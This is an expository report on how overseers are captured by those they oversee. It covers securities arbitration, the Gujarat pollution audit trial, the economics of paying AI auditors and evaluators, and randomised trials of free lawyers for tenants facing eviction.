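A well-informed customer can counter the firm's strikes but still faces arbitrators who have all shifted towards the industry. Such customers are too rare to change how arbitrators behave. If most customers were well informed, arbitrators would have no reason to lean towards firms, and uninformed customers would benefit too. But nobody has a reason to pay for a specialist lawyer to help other people's cases.

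According to the model, assigning arbitrators without asking either side would raise the average award from 53% to 61% of the claim, or by about $60,000. About 60% of the difference comes from firms' better use of strikes, and about 40% comes from a pool of arbitrators that leans toward firms. The estimate for strikes is more secure because the selection data show the firms' advantage directly. The estimate for the pool depends on the model, since comparing arbitrators with one another cannot reveal a leaning they all share.

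The estimate also uses the arbitrators' own sense of fairness as its benchmark. About 40% of them have worked in the securities industry, so their idea of a fair award may already favour firms. Random assignment would expose customers to a wider spread of awards, because the present system eliminates some of the most extreme arbitrators, though mainly the generous ones.

Egan and colleagues used the model to test several changes to the rules.

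| Change | Estimated effect on the average award, in percentage points of the claim |
|---|---|
| Neither side has any say in who is chosen | +8 |
| Lists of 15 names instead of 10 | +3.7 |
| Arbitrators' pay cut by a quarter | +1 |
| Lists of 15 names and six strikes each, as FINRA proposed in 2017 | −0.7 |
| Six strikes each instead of four | −6 |
| Arbitrators' pay doubled | −6 |

Doubling pay, which reformers had suggested as a way to help customers, would lower the average award by about $45,000. For example, suppose an arbitrator thinks 60% is fair and dislikes awarding 55% as much as losing $500. She has a 10% chance of selection if she awards 60% and a 14% chance if she awards 55%. With a fee of $1,200, awarding 60% is worth 0.10 × $1,200 = $120 to her and awarding 55% is worth 0.14 × ($1,200 − $500) = $98, so she awards 60%. With a fee of $2,400, the values are $240 and $266, so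 she awards 55%. Higher pay gives more influence to whoever controls access to the job, because arbitrators want it more.

More generally, the model predicts that decision-makers will favour the party that can choose between them and knows their records. Egan and colleagues compare the model with earlier theoretical work on US bankruptcy, in which companies in debt choose where to file, and judges who want to attract cases come to favour debtors. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user can choose which certified body hears a dispute with a platform, so any bias might favour users, if they can find out how often each body rules for them.

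The choice of intermediary is even more lopsided in AI audits than in arbitration. A brokerage customer can strike four proposed arbitrators, even if poorly informed about them, while job applicants and chatbot users have no say in who audits the system.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit an independent environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's air emissions and waste water. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

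The existing system already had many of the safeguards that people propose for AI auditors. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate renewed every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, and some auditors were evidently inventing measurements.

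The trial covered 473 plants, about half of which the researchers picked at random for the new system in 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on readings | Very little oversight | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of them |
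| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

The repeated measurements were back-checks, in which someone other than the auditor measures again without warning. The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that back-checks might happen, but not which readings the engineers would repeat. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the usual system, which showed how far those auditors' reports were from the truth.

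At these plants, the auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only about 56% of the back-check readings were, so about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. For soot and other fine particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

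Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, where their incentives were different. Better auditors therefore don't explain the drop, and dishonest people are unlikely to have been the main cause of the original problem.

The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. This effect is partly due to a few very dirty plants under the usual system. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its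 harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk.

In the year before the trial, the regulator had penalized about 10% of the plants by cutting off their water or electricity at least once. If it had been unwilling to act, honest audits might have changed nothing.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. The best clue comes from accuracy pay, which began only in the second year. Reported pollution at the plants in the trial fell through the first year, then jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed that year.

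The researchers also had reasons to expect the parts to work together. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought in business, and occasional back-checks might not have outweighed that incentive. If the researchers had assigned auditors but left the price to the market, the fee might not have covered the cost of taking measurements. Higher pay without back-checks would have left auditors free to take both the fee and a side payment from the plant.

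Auditors in the Gujarat trial earned nearly twice the usual fee and reported more honestly, whereas doubling arbitrators' pay would make awards less fair, according to Egan and colleagues. These results are compatible because the incentives differ. An arbitrator earns the higher fee by pleasing the firm, which can strike arbitrators from the list. In Gujarat, the plant had no influence over the auditor's fee or next assignment, and an auditor could lose money by pleasing it.

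### What an honest report has to be worth

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry has a large stake in how the state regulates it, while each member of the public has a small one, so the industry puts more effort into influencing regulators. Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors.

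Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a principal who employs a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor may find evidence that the agent would like to hide, and the agent can offer the supervisor a share of the gain for keeping quiet. To prevent this, the principal must reward a true report with at least as much as the agent would pay to suppress it.

Back-checks reduce the reward needed, because a supervisor who hides evidence now risks exposure. As Duflo and colleagues put it, they raise the bribe that a plant would have to pay. If *w* is the bonus for a true report, *q* the chance of exposure after a false one, *L* what the auditor loses if exposed, and *B* the most the company would pay for silence, an honest report is the better choice for the auditor when

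*w* + *qL* ≥ *B*

Suppose a damaging report would cost an AI company $10 million. If its auditor hides the problem, there is a 20% chance that the auditor will be caught and lose $20 million in future business. Without a bonus for reporting the problem, the auditor's expected loss from hiding it is 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million, so both would gain from a bribe between $4 million and $10 million. Raising the chance of exposure to 50% would raise the expected loss to $10 million and eliminate that range. But if the report would delay an important model and cost the company $100 million, the bonus would have to be at least $80 million even if exposure were certain.

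A large bonus for finding faults would also tempt auditors to exaggerate them. The Gujarat trial avoided this by rewarding auditors when their findings matched the back-checks, whether or not those findings favored the plant.

Matching *B* looks impractical for companies as large as the leading AI developers, so it may be easier to limit what they can offer auditors. A company can reward an auditor by renewing its contract, which, unlike a bribe, is legal and doesn't have to be kept secret or explained. It couldn't do this if it had no say in the auditor's next assignment. Having several auditors examine the same evidence would also help, because the company would have to win over all of them.

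The usual reply is that auditors protect their reputations, since an auditor with many clients has little to gain from lying for one of them and may lose the rest. This works only if failures come to light, as Arthur Andersen's did. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews other ways this can fail. One client may account for too much of an auditor's income, or the auditor may earn more from selling advice to the same company. Some auditors may even benefit from being known as accommodating.

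New AI auditors have little reputation to lose, which Langenbucher argues gives them a rational incentive to issue overly positive certificates. Established accounting and law firms have more to lose, but they may know less about AI. Langenbucher opposes making AI auditors strictly liable for failures, because terms such as "fairness" have no settled definition and auditors would respond with excessive checks. Langenbucher instead proposes accrediting auditors, setting rules on their independence, and having them publish their general methods.

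### Who pays for evaluations of AI models

AI developers now pay some of the firms that assess them. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as customers of a growing industry of outside evaluators, and raises the question of whether evaluators paid by the labs can stay independent. No study has yet re-checked AI evaluators' findings the way the back-checks in Gujarat re-checked pollution auditors' readings, so nobody knows whether paid evaluators are more lenient than unpaid ones.

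*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, says it takes no funding from frontier labs. This removes fees as a source of pressure, but evaluators can still have personal ties to the labs. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work for METR.

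None of this is evidence that the investigation was biased. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to testing models. But it would be hard to find an expert with no such ties. A rule like New York City's, which bars auditors who work for the company or have a financial stake in it, would not cover a spouse's later appointment to a board or a friendship with a former colleague.

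Critics also suspect some evaluators of exaggerating dangers instead of hiding them. Curi reports attacks on evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its effort into reducing the risks of advanced AI. Back-checks would help with both biases, because a second measurement can show that a report was too harsh or too lenient.

An evaluator that accepts no fee still needs access to the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, writes that several frontier companies have voluntarily let some outside organisations examine models before release. A company that grants access voluntarily can withhold it next time, so it can favour lenient evaluators, even unpaid ones, much as a brokerage firm strikes arbitrators from a list. Losing access could hurt a young organisation more than losing a fee if its reputation depends on testing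 the newest models.

Access also determines whether a back-check is possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features standard in established audit industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. Labelling reports with these levels would show readers how much an evaluator could have found, but not whether the evaluator reported all of it.

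On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord under which leading AI companies are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do this, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

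Desai wants assessors to disclose their business relationships before starting work, document how they manage conflicts of interest, and submit to independent quality review. The quality review is the closest of these to a back-check, but what it catches depends on what the reviewer does. A reviewer who reads the assessor's file can find missing steps and poor reasoning, but usually has to repeat some of the tests to find invented results.

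Elon Musk has suggested that AI labs in the United States and China review each other's models. A rival would have expertise that most outsiders lack and little desire to be lenient. But two companies that expect to review each other every year could agree to be lenient, and either could use the review to learn the other's secrets or delay a competing product. Curi reports that some people consider the idea unlikely because the labs compete fiercely.

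### Which of the Gujarat reforms the new laws adopt

The Illinois and California laws of 2026 and New York City's law on hiring software all have rules on auditor independence, but they let the company hire its own auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that in Illinois the developer hires and pays the auditor. The developer and the auditor cannot have financial interests in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

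| Reform in Gujarat | Illinois | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the company assigns the auditor | No | No | No |
| A central fund pays | No; the developer pays, but not by result | No; the company pays, and SB 813 bars payment by result | No; the employer pays |
| Somebody repeats a sample of the auditor's work | No routine back-checks | No routine back-checks in either law; SB 813's detailed criteria are still to come | No routine back-checks |
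| More accurate auditors earn more | No | No | No |

Banning payment by result is sensible, but it covers only the fee for the current audit. Suppose an auditor earns a fixed $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for another five years. A harsh report that ended the relationship would cost the auditor $2.5 million in future fees. Gujarat's limit of three consecutive years with the same plant should have reduced this pressure, but it did not stop the false reports. An auditor who had to leave one plant could still use a reputation for leniency to win work at another.

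California's register of auditors resembles Gujarat's system of certificates. The threat of removal from the register is only as strong as the chance that somebody will discover misconduct. In Gujarat, certificates could be withdrawn throughout the period when 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

Illinois could make discovery even harder. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep a copy while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should exist if a court or a later law requires it. Until then, an official who wanted to check an auditor's work might have only the developer's redacted version. However, DLA Piper also writes that the law ensures auditors get all the materials they need, so they depend less on the company's goodwill than evaluators whose access is voluntary.

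The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. California's SB 813, which lets developers use audits as evidence in court, shows how this might happen. If lenient auditors win more business, as the arbitration model would predict, some developers will have paid for favourable evidence, and the injured person will have to explain to a court why it is unreliable.

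### Could a regulator assign auditors to AI companies?

A state could copy the Gujarat package fairly directly. It could charge each developer a fee, assign an auditor from its register at random, and pay a second auditor to repeat some of the work. Starting with frontier models would be difficult because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, few outside organisations can assess them rigorously and securely. If only three were qualified, each developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the same auditor the next year, and the auditors would know which developers' goodwill they might need later. They might also hesitate to expose one another's mistakes when repeating one another's work.

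Random assignment could also send a specialist in biological weapons to check a company's computer security. A regulator could avoid this by drawing at random only from auditors with the right skills, much as FINRA uses separate lists for different roles on a panel. That would shrink an already small pool, but a reliable fee paid from a central fund might attract more auditors. For the reasons that applied in Gujarat, higher pay should do less harm when the company doesn't control who earns it.

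Back-checks would suit some parts of an AI audit better than others. A second auditor could rerun a sample of test questions on the same version of a model, or check whether the incidents in the company's logs match those in the report. Small differences in test results would be normal, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The company would have to preserve the version that the first auditor tested, because a back-check on an updated model could not show whether the original report had been accurate. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

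Back-checking is harder when the auditor must judge whether a company's plan for managing catastrophic risk is adequate. Two honest experts may disagree, so a difference between their reports would not show that either had given in to pressure. Paying auditors for agreement could encourage them to guess what the second auditor will say instead of reporting an unusual concern. For these parts of an audit, assigning the auditor independently and publishing both opinions would be safer than paying for accuracy.

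New York's hiring audits would be a much easier place to try all these measures together, because many firms can do the calculation, the formula is fixed, and the data fit in a table. The city could assign the auditors, charge employers a flat fee, and have someone else recalculate a random fifth of the results from the original applicant records. Those checks would quickly expose errors such as impact ratios above 1, and the city could measure how often auditors had wrongly reported that a tool treated groups alike. The measures would not help with employers who decide that the law does not cover them, because their tools would never reach an auditor.

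## Whether a representative changes the outcome: trials of free lawyers

An honest report of a fault helps the user only if somebody acts on it. This last step is easiest to study in the work of advocates, because courts and tribunals record who won. Some legal aid organisations, which have more applicants than lawyers, have let researchers decide by lottery who gets a lawyer. Most of these randomised trials involve tenants facing eviction in the United States, where people accused of crimes have a right to a free lawyer but most tenants do not.

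### The offer of a lawyer and the use of one

Researchers can randomise the offer of a lawyer, but they cannot make anyone accept it. Some tenants ignore the offer, and some who never get one find a lawyer elsewhere. Researchers can therefore estimate two effects. The effect of the offer is the difference in average outcomes between everyone who was offered a lawyer and everyone who was not, whether or not they used one. The effect of use is the average difference a lawyer made to people who had one only because of the offer.

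Suppose a charity draws lots among 200 tenants and offers lawyers to 100 of them. Eighty of those 100 use a lawyer, as do five of the 100 without an offer, so the offer raises the use of lawyers by 75 percentage points. The court rules against 45 tenants in the group with offers and 60 in the other group, so the offer cuts eviction judgments by 15 points. If the offer helped only by getting people a lawyer, then

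effect of use = effect of offer / increase in use = 15 / 0.75 = 20 points

Comparing the tenants who accepted a lawyer with the group that got no offer would overstate the lawyers' effect. Suppose that 18 of the 20 tenants who ignored the offer lost because they never came to court. Then only 27 of the 80 who accepted lost, or 34%, compared with 60% of the group that got no offer, and lawyers would seem to cut judgments by 26 points. The extra six points appear because only the group that got no offer still includes the people most likely to lose.

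Caspi and Rafkin (2024) point out in *Legal Assistance for Evictions* that evaluators of a Californian trial made this kind of mistake. The evaluators excluded 31 tenants who had an offer but no lawyer and 10 who had a lawyer but no offer, which undid the randomisation. Studies without randomisation have worse problems, because determined clients seek out lawyers and lawyers choose promising cases. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) reviewed dozens of studies of legal representation in the United States and considered only two credible, both randomised.

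A tenant deciding whether to accept a free lawyer needs to know how much having one helps, but a city deciding whether to fund the offer needs to know the effect of offering one. These effects can differ greatly if many tenants who are offered a lawyer never use one. Washington State gives poor tenants a right to a lawyer, yet PRB's *Legal aid for evicted tenants shows health benefits* reports that only 45% of evicted tenants had one, compared with 97% of landlords. The share among all tenants in court may be higher, since the 45% leaves out tenants whose lawyers prevented their eviction.

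### Early trials with conflicting results

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reported the first randomised trial of lawyers for poor tenants. The trial ran in New York City's Housing Court in 1993 and 1994 and recruited tenants from the queue at the courthouse. The court gave final judgments against 22% of tenants with a lawyer and 51% of those without, a gap of 29 percentage points. Caspi and Rafkin put the effect of offering a lawyer at 20 points. Tenants with lawyers were also more likely to get agreements that required the landlord to make repairs or reduce the rent. Seron and colleagues found that cases with lawyers took longer to reach judgment but involved fewer motions, which are formal requests to the judge.

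Greiner and Pattanayak's own trial is closer to Noon's Medicaid appeal, and its result was less encouraging. It covered 207 appeals over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, which law students run under faculty supervision, offered to represent randomly selected claimants. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether they won, but it delayed the decision by about two weeks. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not a large one. The state had wrongly refused benefits to about a third of the bureau's clients, who would eventually win. The offer probably made many of them wait longer for their money.

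Greiner and Pattanayak describe the bureau's work as high-quality and suggest other reasons for the result. People who sought out the bureau may have been unusually capable, the issues may have been simple, or the judges may have been good at dealing with people without lawyers. If the judges were the reason, the result reflects well on the tribunal, because claimants could get a fair hearing without help.

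Two eviction trials in Massachusetts then produced different results. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) found that in the District Court, about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In the Housing Court, the same researchers found no benefit from such an offer. The researchers' slides and *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, show how much the two trials differed.

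| | District Court | Housing Court |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants with an offer of full representation | 76 | 85 |
| Tenants without one | 53 | 99 |
| Help for tenants without an offer | A class and help with forms | Limited help, and referral to a lawyer for the day |
| How tenants came to the trial | Targeted recruitment | Word of mouth |
| Landlords with a lawyer | 86–96% | 55–58% |
| Tenants' lawyers | More confrontational | Preferred to make deals |

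More than half of the Housing Court tenants without an offer used a lawyer for the day, who could help them at the courthouse, so the trial compared a lot of legal help with a little. Lawyers spent an average of 12.4 hours on each case in the group with offers and 1.7 hours in the other, and the extra time made no measurable difference. In the District Court, only 11% of tenants without an offer had a lawyer, while their landlords usually had one.

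J-PAL also reports that a housing specialist led the Housing Court's mediation sessions forcefully and that the judge encouraged settlement, which may have left lawyers less room to influence the result. The two small trials differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. WSIPP, a research institute set up by Washington State, combined five estimates of how civil legal aid affects the chance of a good legal outcome. The average effect was modest and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

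### When a whole city offers lawyers

New York City later began offering free lawyers to all low-income tenants, a few zip codes at a time. Cassidy and Currie (2022) measured the effect by comparing changes in areas that already had the programme with changes in areas still waiting for it, assuming that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. *How a program in NYC made a 'huge difference' for poor tenants* (2022) gives figures from the first version of their study, which covered 727,703 cases. Tenants who gained a lawyer had 62% fewer judgments giving the landlord possession and 72% fewer eviction warrants, and were ordered to pay 85% less. Landry, in *The Effect of Access to Council on Evictions*, also used the gradual rollout and estimated that the programme reduced evictions by 23 percentage points.

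*Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (Wang, McMurtry and Han, 2026) compared Kansas City, Missouri, with neighbouring municipalities before and after the city introduced free lawyers for tenants in 2022. The programme reduced eviction judgments and default judgments, which a court gives when the tenant does not respond or appear. *All about the tenant right to counsel in Kansas City* (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, 2026) quotes a fall within the city from 45.9% to 37.5% in the share of cases ending in default judgments, and from 60.7% to 50.9% in the share ending in eviction judgments. The number of tenants with lawyers tripled over three years, though legal aid offices still had too few staff to meet demand.

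Tenants without a lawyer may have benefited too. Missouri law requires landlords to file the lease and a record of the rent owed along with the eviction claim. Courts did not enforce this before the programme, but local legal aid providers say judges now enforce it strictly. A lottery among tenants in the same court would not measure this benefit, because stricter enforcement would help tenants both with and without lawyers.

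A citywide programme can also have costs that would not show up in a small trial. If evictions take longer, landlords may charge more to cover the risk of unpaid rent. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that New York's programme raised advertised rents by $22 to $38 a month within two years, while Landry found no significant increase. If Collinson and colleagues are right, tenants who never go to court are paying for part of the protection.

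### Memphis before and after the rent money ran out

Caspi and Rafkin's trial in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest of the eviction trials and explains the most about when lawyers help. Tenants in Tennessee can be evicted for any amount of unpaid rent and have few defences. About 91% of landlords in the county had a lawyer, compared with 5% of tenants.

A local non-profit, The Works, ran the programme from March 2022. Caspi and Rafkin compared 307 tenants to whom it offered a lawyer with 833 who got only an email with basic information about their rights. Two staff lawyers handled most of the cases. Another 14 lawyers, who normally worked in other areas of law, took the rest at a reduced fee. Each case cost The Works about $250 to $325.

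The offer raised the use of the programme's lawyers by 60.8 percentage points and reduced eviction judgments within 180 days by 13.9 points. From these figures, Caspi and Rafkin estimated that using a lawyer reduced judgments by 22.5 points, from 61.0% among tenants without an offer. Dividing 13.9 by 60.8 gives a slightly different result, 22.9 points, because the researchers adjusted each estimate separately for tenants' characteristics. Lawyers also roughly halved the average sum that courts ordered tenants to pay, from $2,311 to about $1,100.

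For the first ten months of the trial, lawyers could help their clients apply to a $100 million pandemic programme that paid overdue rent and usually a month's rent in advance. The programme made its last payments at the end of December 2022, but the trial continued until November 2023, so Caspi and Rafkin could compare the effect of using a lawyer while the money was available and after it ended.

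| Outcome | While rental assistance lasted | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction judgment within 30 days | −39.0 points, from 40.8% | −18.6 points, from 57.3% |
| Eviction judgment within 180 days | −36.6 points, from 57.0% | −8.0 points, from 67.2%; within chance |
| Settlement or dismissal within 180 days | +26.2 points, from 35.2% | +9.4 points, from 27.1%; within chance |
| Postponement of the case | +33.1 points, from 50.1% | +37.9 points, from 46.2% |

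The estimated reduction of 8.0 points has a standard error of 6.9, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 21.5 points to an increase of about 5.5. Lawyers may therefore still have prevented some evictions after the money ran out. But the effect was 28.7 points smaller than before, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The end of rental assistance was not randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time. Caspi and Rafkin checked for changes in the tenants, the lawyers and their tactics, and found nothing that explained the drop. An offer of a lawyer raised a tenant's chance of getting rental assistance by 23.8 points. When they adjusted for who received the money, the effect of the offer while assistance was available fell from 20.8 to 8.8 points, closer to the 4.2 points they found with the same method after assistance ended.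 By this calculation, rental assistance explained 72% of the difference between the two periods.

The researchers gave newer figures in *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), an interview on the Harvard Law School podcast Proof Over Precedent. While rental assistance was available, courts issued eviction judgments against 63% of tenants who were not offered a lawyer and 20% of those who used one. After it ran out, there was no detectable difference at 180 days. Rafkin now estimated that rental assistance explained about 50% of the gap, less than in the 2024 draft, which leaves more room for other causes. The study was still a working paper in May 2026.

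Rental assistance without a lawyer may not have been enough either. Caspi and Rafkin cite two studies in which it had only small effects on evictions. A landlord could refuse the payment and continue the case. A lawyer could ask the court for more time, assure the landlord that the money was coming, and get the landlord to drop the case in exchange for it. The Works also gave about 200 tenants a counsellor who could advise them but not go to court. Caspi said in the interview that this was not enough, but many of the counsellors reached tenants too late for a fair test.

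Even in a free programme, most applicants did not get a lawyer. *Right to Counsel A Memphis Pilot Program Report* (2025) records that 2,631 people applied, 960 met the requirements, and the programme selected 337 to represent, or 13% of applicants. The Works also helped fund Caspi and Rafkin's research, and Rafkin's partner worked there for part of the trial. The researchers disclosed both facts and kept full editorial control. They also reported less favourable results for the second period, which gives some reassurance that these ties did not shape the findings.

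An eviction judgment is also an imperfect measure of whether a tenant loses their home. A tenant may leave under pressure before the court rules, or lose in court but reach an agreement and stay. Caspi and Rafkin surveyed tenants several months after they applied and found that having a lawyer had almost no effect on whether they had moved. But only 39% responded, and tenants who had lost in court were less likely to respond.

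### What the lawyers contributed

In the well-run trials, a lottery gave both groups a similar mix of strong and weak cases, so differences in merit cannot explain the effects. Seron and colleagues therefore describe their result as independent of the merits. The law still affects what a lawyer can do. In New York, a tenant can argue that the landlord is overcharging or make a counterclaim about the condition of the home. In Memphis, a tenant who owed rent often had no defence, even with a good lawyer.

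Procedural skill seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The Works' two specialists got somewhat better results than the lawyers from other fields, but chance could explain the difference in judgments. The specialists were clearly more likely to get a case postponed, even though The Works had told the other lawyers to request a postponement first. The Works assigned lawyers by availability, not by lottery, so this comparison is weaker than the main trial.

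Delay helps a tenant who needs time to find money or another home. Caspi and Rafkin interviewed a man who used a wheelchair and knew he would eventually have to leave. The delays his lawyer obtained gave him time to find an accessible flat and avoid homelessness. But delay alone rarely saves a tenancy. In a simulation in Maas's *Can Policy Interventions Reduce Evictions?*, legal aid slowed evictions, and the median tenant who benefited stayed four more months. Only 12% of these tenants would have paid rent in at least 10 of the following 12 months. In the unemployment appeals, delay hurt the people the lawyers were trying to help, because they were waiting for benefits.

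The lawyers' style could plausibly explain the conflicting results in Massachusetts, where the more confrontational lawyers did better. But no trial has randomly assigned tenants to lawyers with different styles, and the two courts differed in several other ways.

Access to resources is the explanation with the strongest support, mostly from Memphis. Rafkin noted in the interview that lawyers in the early New York trial could also obtain emergency rent money for their clients. When the researchers compared eviction studies, whether such money was available explained slightly more than half of the variation in the results. That estimate rests on a handful of studies that differ in many other ways. AEA RCT Registry's *Legal Aid in the Eviction Context* (2025) lists another completed randomised study, in Tulsa, Oklahoma, which may help test this explanation.

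*Lawyers Aren't Rent* (Brodie and Bowman, 2023) argues that most poor tenants facing eviction need rent money more than a lawyer, since about three-quarters of cases are about unpaid rent. The Memphis results support the paper's point about the limits of lawyers, but the weak effect of money alone suggests that many tenants need both money and a lawyer. Jim Greiner, who ran the Massachusetts trials and hosted the interview, suggested that stronger legal defences could have a similar effect to rental assistance, because they would also give lawyers something to use.

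### From tenants to users of AI systems

The trials are most relevant to automated decisions that a person can appeal, such as Noon's refusal. Kolosova could help Noon because the state had probably misapplied a rule and there was a process that could restore Noon's coverage. A lawyer would have less to offer if the system had applied a harsh rule correctly, just as the Memphis lawyers had little to offer clients who owed rent and had no defence. Greiner and Pattanayak's trial also gives reason to doubt that every benefit appeal needs a lawyer. However, someone appealing over unemployment benefits usually knows why the job ended, whereas Noon had no way of knowing which formula the software had used. A representative may therefore add more when the dispute is about a hidden calculation, if they can obtain that calculation.

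Someone who has received bad advice from a chatbot is harder for an advocate to find and help than a tenant facing eviction. A landlord has to file a court case to evict a tenant, which tells the tenant that there is a dispute and creates a public record. The Works used such records to send a postcard to every address in the county with an eviction case. There is no comparable list of people who have received a wrong answer from a chatbot. These people also have no hearing to attend, and an advocate who finds the mistake would first have to find somebody with the power to order a remedy. Where a forum does exist, the company will often know it better than the user does, just as landlords and their lawyers know eviction courts better than tenants do.

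The document rule in Kansas City would transfer more easily. A government office could be required to send the data and the calculation with every automated refusal, and a tribunal could reject any decision sent without them. An advocate would then start with the evidence instead of asking for it. Under this rule, Robodebt's letters would have had to show the averaging, and a claimant like Mr S might have seen the error himself.

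Users' enthusiasm for a representative would be a poor measure of whether it corrects mistakes. After rental assistance ended in Memphis, Caspi and Rafkin offered 227 applicants choices between a lawyer and various sums of cash, and carried out some of those choices. On average, applicants valued a lawyer at $691, and 42% preferred one to $1,000, although their average income was about $1,400 a month. They expected lawyers to reduce judgments by about 22 percentage points, which was near the largest reduction consistent with the trial's results. More of them hoped a lawyer would reduce their stress (63%) than hoped to beat the landlord in court (39%). Relief from stress is a real benefit, but an AI company could provide it with a sympathetic helpline that never changed a decision.

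Legal aid offices could use the same method to test whether representation helps people challenge automated decisions. An office that cannot help every refused claimant could choose among them by lottery, then record how many refusals the agency reversed and how long the claimants waited for their money. It would also need to check whether the agency had fixed the underlying fault, because comparing claimants with and without a lawyer would miss that benefit.

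## The advantage of companies that return to the same forum

A landlord's lawyer has usually been to eviction court many more times than the tenant. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter argued that a court can apply the law impartially and still favour parties who keep coming back, because they can plan across cases. Galanter's typical repeat player expects more disputes of the same kind, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-term interests. A one-shotter, who rarely goes to court, has a claim that is either so large that losing it would be a disaster or too small to be worth the cost of pursuing. Galanter called the argument speculative, and researchers have been testing it since.

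### What a company gains by returning

A company that has dealt with earlier claims has an advantage before a new dispute begins. It knows which documents mattered, so it can rewrite its standard contract and keep the records it will need. Its lawyers can reuse a defence they have already refined, while the claimant's lawyer may be preparing a case from scratch.

People who return also get to know the officials. Galanter cites a study of a small claims court where the clerk scheduled cases so that one or two of the creditors who sued most often appeared each day. This evened out the clerk's work and saved the creditors some trips. The only other favouritism the researcher saw was that the clerk seemed more willing to believe the familiar creditor than the debtor, who was a stranger.

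A company with many cases can also take risks that an individual cannot. Suppose an insurer faces 1,000 unrelated claims, each equally likely to cost it $100,000 or nothing. If none settle, its average cost will almost certainly fall between $45,000 and $55,000 a claim. But each claimant would get either $100,000 or nothing, and may sensibly accept $35,000 to avoid that risk. If all 1,000 accept, the insurer saves about $15 million.

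A company with a reputation to protect can credibly refuse to settle, because giving in would encourage the next claimant. But Galanter notes that a one-shotter can sometimes fight harder, because they don't have to fear reprisals in a later dispute.

The advantage that matters most for precedent is what Galanter calls playing for rules. Suppose a customer with a $10,000 claim has a 60% chance of winning a ruling that would cost the company another $2 million in later cases. Going to judgment has an expected cost to the company of 0.6 × $2.01 million, or about $1.2 million, and an expected value to the customer of $6,000. Both are better off if the company settles for the full $10,000, or even five times that. But when they settle, later customers lose the chance of a ruling that would have helped them.

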